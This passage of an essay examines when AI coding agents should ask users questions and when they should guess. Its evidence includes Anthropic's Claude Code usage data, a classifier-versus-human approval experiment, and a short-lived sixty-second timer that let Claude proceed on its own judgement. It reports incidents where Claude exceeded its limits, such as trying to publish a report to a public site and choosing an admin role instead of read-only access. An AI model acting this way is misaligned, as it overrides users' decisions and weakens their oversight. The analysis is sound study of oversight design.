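(1 − p) × L < c,   or   p > 1 − c / L
```

The table uses the earlier figures of 5 points for a daytime message and 40 for a phone call at 3 a.m.

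| A wrong guess means | Loss | Accuracy needed to skip a message | Accuracy needed to skip a night call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film | 10 | 50% | Any |
| The wrong flight | 100 | 95% | 60% |
| A missed court hearing | 1,100 | 99.5% | 96.4% |

At 74% accuracy, which Ellis and Huang measured, a guess is worthwhile only if a mistake would do less than about four times as much harm as asking the question. That is true for choosing films, seats and the order of slides, but not for buying a nonrefundable ticket while the traveller is awake to answer.

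People's inconsistency weakens this argument somewhat. If someone would give a different answer in two weeks, today's answer is an imperfect guide to their lasting preferences, and a model that predicts their answers almost as well as they repeat them loses less by guessing. But a booking agent needs to know what the traveller wants for this trip, and today's answer is enough for that, even if the traveller would answer differently next month.

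The formula also assumes that every mistake is equally harmful. Suppose a model correctly predicts "price" for 95 of 100 travellers and gets five wrong. If those five have a slightly worse journey, at a loss of 20 points each, guessing loses 100 points in total, while asking everyone loses 500. If the five said "time" because they had court hearings, guessing loses 5,500 points, even though the model is still 95% accurate.

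The second case may well be more common, because people often want something unusual for a reason, and that reason makes a mistake serious. Most of what the twins missed was also stable, so a traveller whom the model misjudges today will probably get the wrong flight next time too. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Richer data can narrow such gaps, as it did for income and education in Park and colleagues' study, but someone has to measure the gaps first.

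Developers can report accuracy separately for people whose answers differ from the most common one. An agent that can't tell whether a user is one of these people can ask something quicker than its full list of questions, such as "I'm about to book the cheaper flight, which gets in nine hours later. Is there any reason you need to be home sooner?"

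## Usage data and incident reports from deployed products

Companies that sell agents can see what happens when an agent questions people about their own work, whereas most of the experiments on agents' questions used simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and compares how often Claude stopped to ask something with how often people interrupted it.

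### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic measured the share of turns in which Claude asked a question and the share in which the user interrupted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Claude also rated how complex each user's goal was. Questions and interruptions were both more common on complex goals, but questions increased faster, and Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post by a company that sells content-management software, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. If those figures are right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest goals.

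Anthropic also listed the most common reasons for Claude's stops. The last column sorts them by what the person had to supply.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Often a preference or priority |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Something they can observe |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What they meant |
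| To get missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | A secret or an access right |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Claude needed information in 81% of its stops and permission in 11%. The 11% probably excludes most permission prompts from Claude Code's software, because a user can answer those without ending the turn.

A model can't sensibly answer the requests for test results and credentials, which together make up a third of the stops. An invented access token won't work, and an invented test result is worse because Claude might then repair a fault that doesn't exist. When Claude offers a choice between approaches, a model could at least predict what the user would pick. Some of these choices depend on the user's priorities, such as whether they want a quick fix or a thorough rewrite. Others may have a better answer that Claude could have found with more work, so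 the 35% figure for these stops doesn't measure how often Claude needed the user's preference.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of these users were probably providing information that Claude should have asked for. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 5%, users changed their requirements partway through the task. A question at the start would not have helped those who changed their minds only after seeing some of the work.

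Newer users automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low. People seem to stop checking each action as they learn to trust the agent, but still step in when they want something different.

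Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on Claude. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, but Claude Code asks the most questions on complex tasks, so an agent can need more answers from people as its work gets harder, even if it needs fewer approvals.

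These figures don't measure how good Claude's questions were. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks. It is also impossible to identify in the data most cases where Claude guessed without telling the user. If it guessed a preference wrong and the user never noticed, the turn counts as an ordinary finished one.

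Claude also assigned the reasons in the table afterwards, by reading each pause with the surrounding session and grouping similar reasons. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying conversations because of privacy constraints, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. "To clarify a vague request" is therefore a model's interpretation of a transcript, and may differ from what caused Claude to stop. Anthropic reports a margin of error below 0.9% for the rates at each level of complexity, but this covers chance variation in the sample, not mistakes in classification.

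All the data comes from one company, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, where they can test the result by running it. If an agent guesses wrong about a trip, the traveller may not find out until the airport. Among nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which suggests that people can undo most individual actions. But one wrong guess can affect many actions. If an agent spends a day editing the wrong database, the user can reverse every edit but still loses a day's work.

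The sessions also date from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code required manual approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so Claude may ask less often now than it did in the study. However, Matins (2026), a newsletter on Claude Code updates, reported in May that auto mode had stopped silently skipping questions that a user had built into a workflow.

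### Approving actions and rejecting plans

When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Each permission prompt covers a single action, such as running a command.

A program that approved everything would match people's answers to permission prompts 97% of the time, but their answers on plans only 61% of the time. An answer on a plan therefore gives the agent about five times as much information on average, 0.96 bits compared with 0.19 bits for a permission prompt.

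Agreement with users is a poor test of an approval, though, because people may click without reading. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. Its published totals imply these results:

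| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937. People also became less careful as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

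The testers weren't risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with real customer records at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each reviewer caught, but not how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had a denial, but that figure doesn't show how many denials were justified.

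Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from accounts that allow such analysis, all from May and June 2026 and all flagged by its safety systems. A model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

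The experiment is good evidence for automating some approvals because the classifier was right on 800 of the 806 commands where its verdict differed from the tester's. The researchers could score it only because they had a standard for "dangerous" that did not depend on what the tester wanted. Questions about preferences have no such standard, so a model whose answers differed from users' own on 800 preferences would be wrong about nearly all of them.

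In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do. The classifier could reject the public site without information about which acceptable destination the user would prefer. In another case, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier could catch the mismatch because the user had already specified read-only access.

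The figure for plans is weaker evidence about preferences. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected them. Some plans may have had technical mistakes that a second model could have found, and people who ask for a plan may be the ones who intend to examine it. Still, a plan usually involves several choices about what to build and how, and users rejected plans 13 times as often as they rejected individual actions. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports how often a model could predict users' answers to Claude's questions, which is the most relevant figure. The company could measure this by hiding recorded answers from a model and having it predict them, as the researchers did with digital twins.

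Many users had automated their approvals before auto mode became the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, where a question from Claude may be the only thing that stops the work.

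### The sixty-second timer in Claude Code

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited only 60 seconds for answers to Claude's questions. The release notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes, including minor ones such as how a double-click selects a web address, but not the 60-second limit.

The developer Olaf Alders later published a detailed account of how the timer worked. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece that argues for no-code platforms, summarises his findings. If a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, the question tool told Claude that the user "may be away from keyboard" and that it should "proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far". The dialog looked like any other question until a countdown appeared for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only some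 of a set of questions, the tool submitted those answers and Claude guessed the rest. The timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals.

Anthropic has confirmed the main facts. Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the change was his. He apologised and said it should have been optional and listed in the changelog. The finer details depend on Alders's account. Alders said in the same discussion that Claude had done the research and that only the prose was human. The description of the countdown is therefore based partly on Claude's reading of the code, although several users independently reported the 60-second limit.

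On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented variable that controlled the timeout. The issue drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. While it was open, Anthropic released version 2.1.199, again without mentioning the timer in the release notes. In version 2.1.200, Anthropic changed the question dialogs to "no longer auto-continue by default" and let users opt into a timeout. According to Anthropic's *Week 27* (2026), that version was out by 3 July, so new releases had the timer on by default for about two days.

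Shihipar said he had received a lot of feedback about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. The critic agreed that this was a problem, having once left Claude on a job meant to take hours and returned to find that it had asked a question near the start. Suppose a programmer leaves an eight-hour job running overnight and Claude asks something after five minutes. If Claude waits, the programmer loses almost the whole night. If it makes a guess with a 70% chance of being right, the programmer gets useful work on seven nights out of ten. On the other three, the programmer throws away work that would not exist if Claude had waited, provided that Claude has changed nothing outside the project. One user in the discussion preferred Claude to go ahead without an answer, because this made several agents easier to manage and the user could correct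 a wrong choice afterwards.

But 60 seconds is too short to tell an absent user from one who is thinking. Another user in the discussion turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in some documentation, and Claude moved on before they turned back. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes a user who spent more than a minute choosing lunch. The timer can save hours when the user is asleep, but when they would have replied after two minutes, it saves only one minute and takes the decision away from them. A longer timeout would separate these cases better and still save most of the hours lost overnight.

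Long jobs may also make up only a small share of use. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The timer applied to everyone's questions, even though few users may have had long jobs. But the data probably understates how many people wanted a long run, because a question ends a turn. If Claude was supposed to work all night but stopped after five minutes to ask a question, that counts as a five-minute turn.

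Critics also saw the timer as dangerous. In one hypothetical example, Claude might ask whether to deploy a program to a test server or the live one, then carry on without an answer while the user was away. If the user had switched off permission prompts, nothing else would stop it. The complaints users described in detail were about wasted work and losing control of a decision, not destroyed data.

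One reply to this criticism was that users should limit what the agent can reach rather than rely on a question for protection, because Claude might never ask it. The experiments on asking support that advice, since capable agents often went ahead without noticing that anything was missing. Shihipar also wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a "safety gate", though it had become one for some users. Restricting access can keep an agent away from the live server, but it can't determine which of two harmless designs the user wants. People had arranged their work around those design questions too. The popular plugin Superpowers begins by asking the user many questions about what a product should do, and a timer could skip them all.

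The same July release included a gentler remedy for blocked jobs. Background sessions can now notify users when they need input, so that users can come back and answer. Some background agents also now submit finished code as a draft for review instead of stopping to ask. The agent is still guessing that the user wants a draft, but the user can see it and reject it.

Users can also say before they leave whether the agent should work without them. One person in the discussion had good results from telling Claude that they were going to make dinner and that it should work alone for the next two hours. This authorized Claude to make its own choices for a limited time. Claude also knew how long a question would go unanswered, which can't be predicted with a timer.

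The timer's message was at least accurate in stating that no one had replied, so Claude could treat its next choice as its own guess and mention it in its summary. The treatment of half-finished answers was worse because it mixed the user's choices with Claude's guesses. Unless Claude kept track of which was which, the user would have had to remember where they had stopped answering.

Claude Code now waits for an answer unless the user chooses a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. It reads this choice only from the user's own settings, so a shared project file can't turn the timer on for everyone who opens the project. Tsukuboshi recommends matching the timeout to the task and not relying on it too heavily, because an answer reflects the user's judgement. Since a later update, when an application runs Claude Code without the usual interface, the question tool also rejects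 an answer from that application if it sets an undocumented timeout field.

Alders objected that the program still contained the code for continuing automatically, and that a single setting could turn it on. But the user now makes that choice. A user who picks ten minutes has agreed that Claude may guess after that time, whereas on 1 July Anthropic had not asked anyone for that agreement.

### Skipped questions in Cursor and Codex

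Cursor, the code editor whose agents received false reports of skipped questions, also put a time limit on questions. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a report on the company's forum about a June 2026 build, says that Cursor skipped questions when time ran out, which could erase what the user was typing and leave the chat in a broken state. A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff says that recent builds no longer skip questions automatically and wait as long as necessary.

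DevinBaillie reported a fault with a different cause, a dropped connection, that interfered with the answer in a similar way. The three cases differ mainly in the information available to the agent afterwards.

| Case | What ended the question | What the agent could tell | Current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's timer | 60 seconds without a reply | That nobody had answered | Waits unless the user sets a timeout |
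| Cursor's timer | A time limit | Not established | Waits, according to the forum reply |
| Cursor's connection fault | A dropped connection | Nothing, because the message matched a real skip | Question stays open from version 3.10, according to staff |

Training a better model would not have fixed the connection fault. Continuing is correct after a real skip, and no model could have told the false skip from a real one, because only the software could detect that the connection had dropped. The Model Context Protocol already distinguishes a refusal from a dismissed dialog, and a product could also report timeouts and lost connections separately.

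There is much less evidence on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One user in the Hacker News discussion wrote that Codex had a 60-second timeout that OpenAI would not let people disable, and that some had modified its open-source code to add the option. Another remembered a similar feature in the Codex plugin for VS Code that quickly disappeared. They may have been describing different versions or parts of the product. These are users' recollections, not statements from OpenAI, so they don't establish whether Codex still answers its own questions.

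One commenter on the Claude Code timer argued that its question tool handles authorisation, missing information and preferences, and that these should not share a single timeout policy. The reasons in Anthropic's February study support this. A timer doesn't help when Claude needs an access token, because Claude still won't have it when time runs out. If the question is which of two page layouts the user prefers, Claude could build one after ten minutes and say that it guessed. But it should keep waiting if it needs permission to deploy to a live server.

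Another commenter complained that the dialog gave Claude no way to mark how serious a question was. A field for this would let a minor question expire while an important one stayed open. But Claude would have to fill in the field, and an agent that doesn't know about the court hearing would probably mark "price or time?" as minor.
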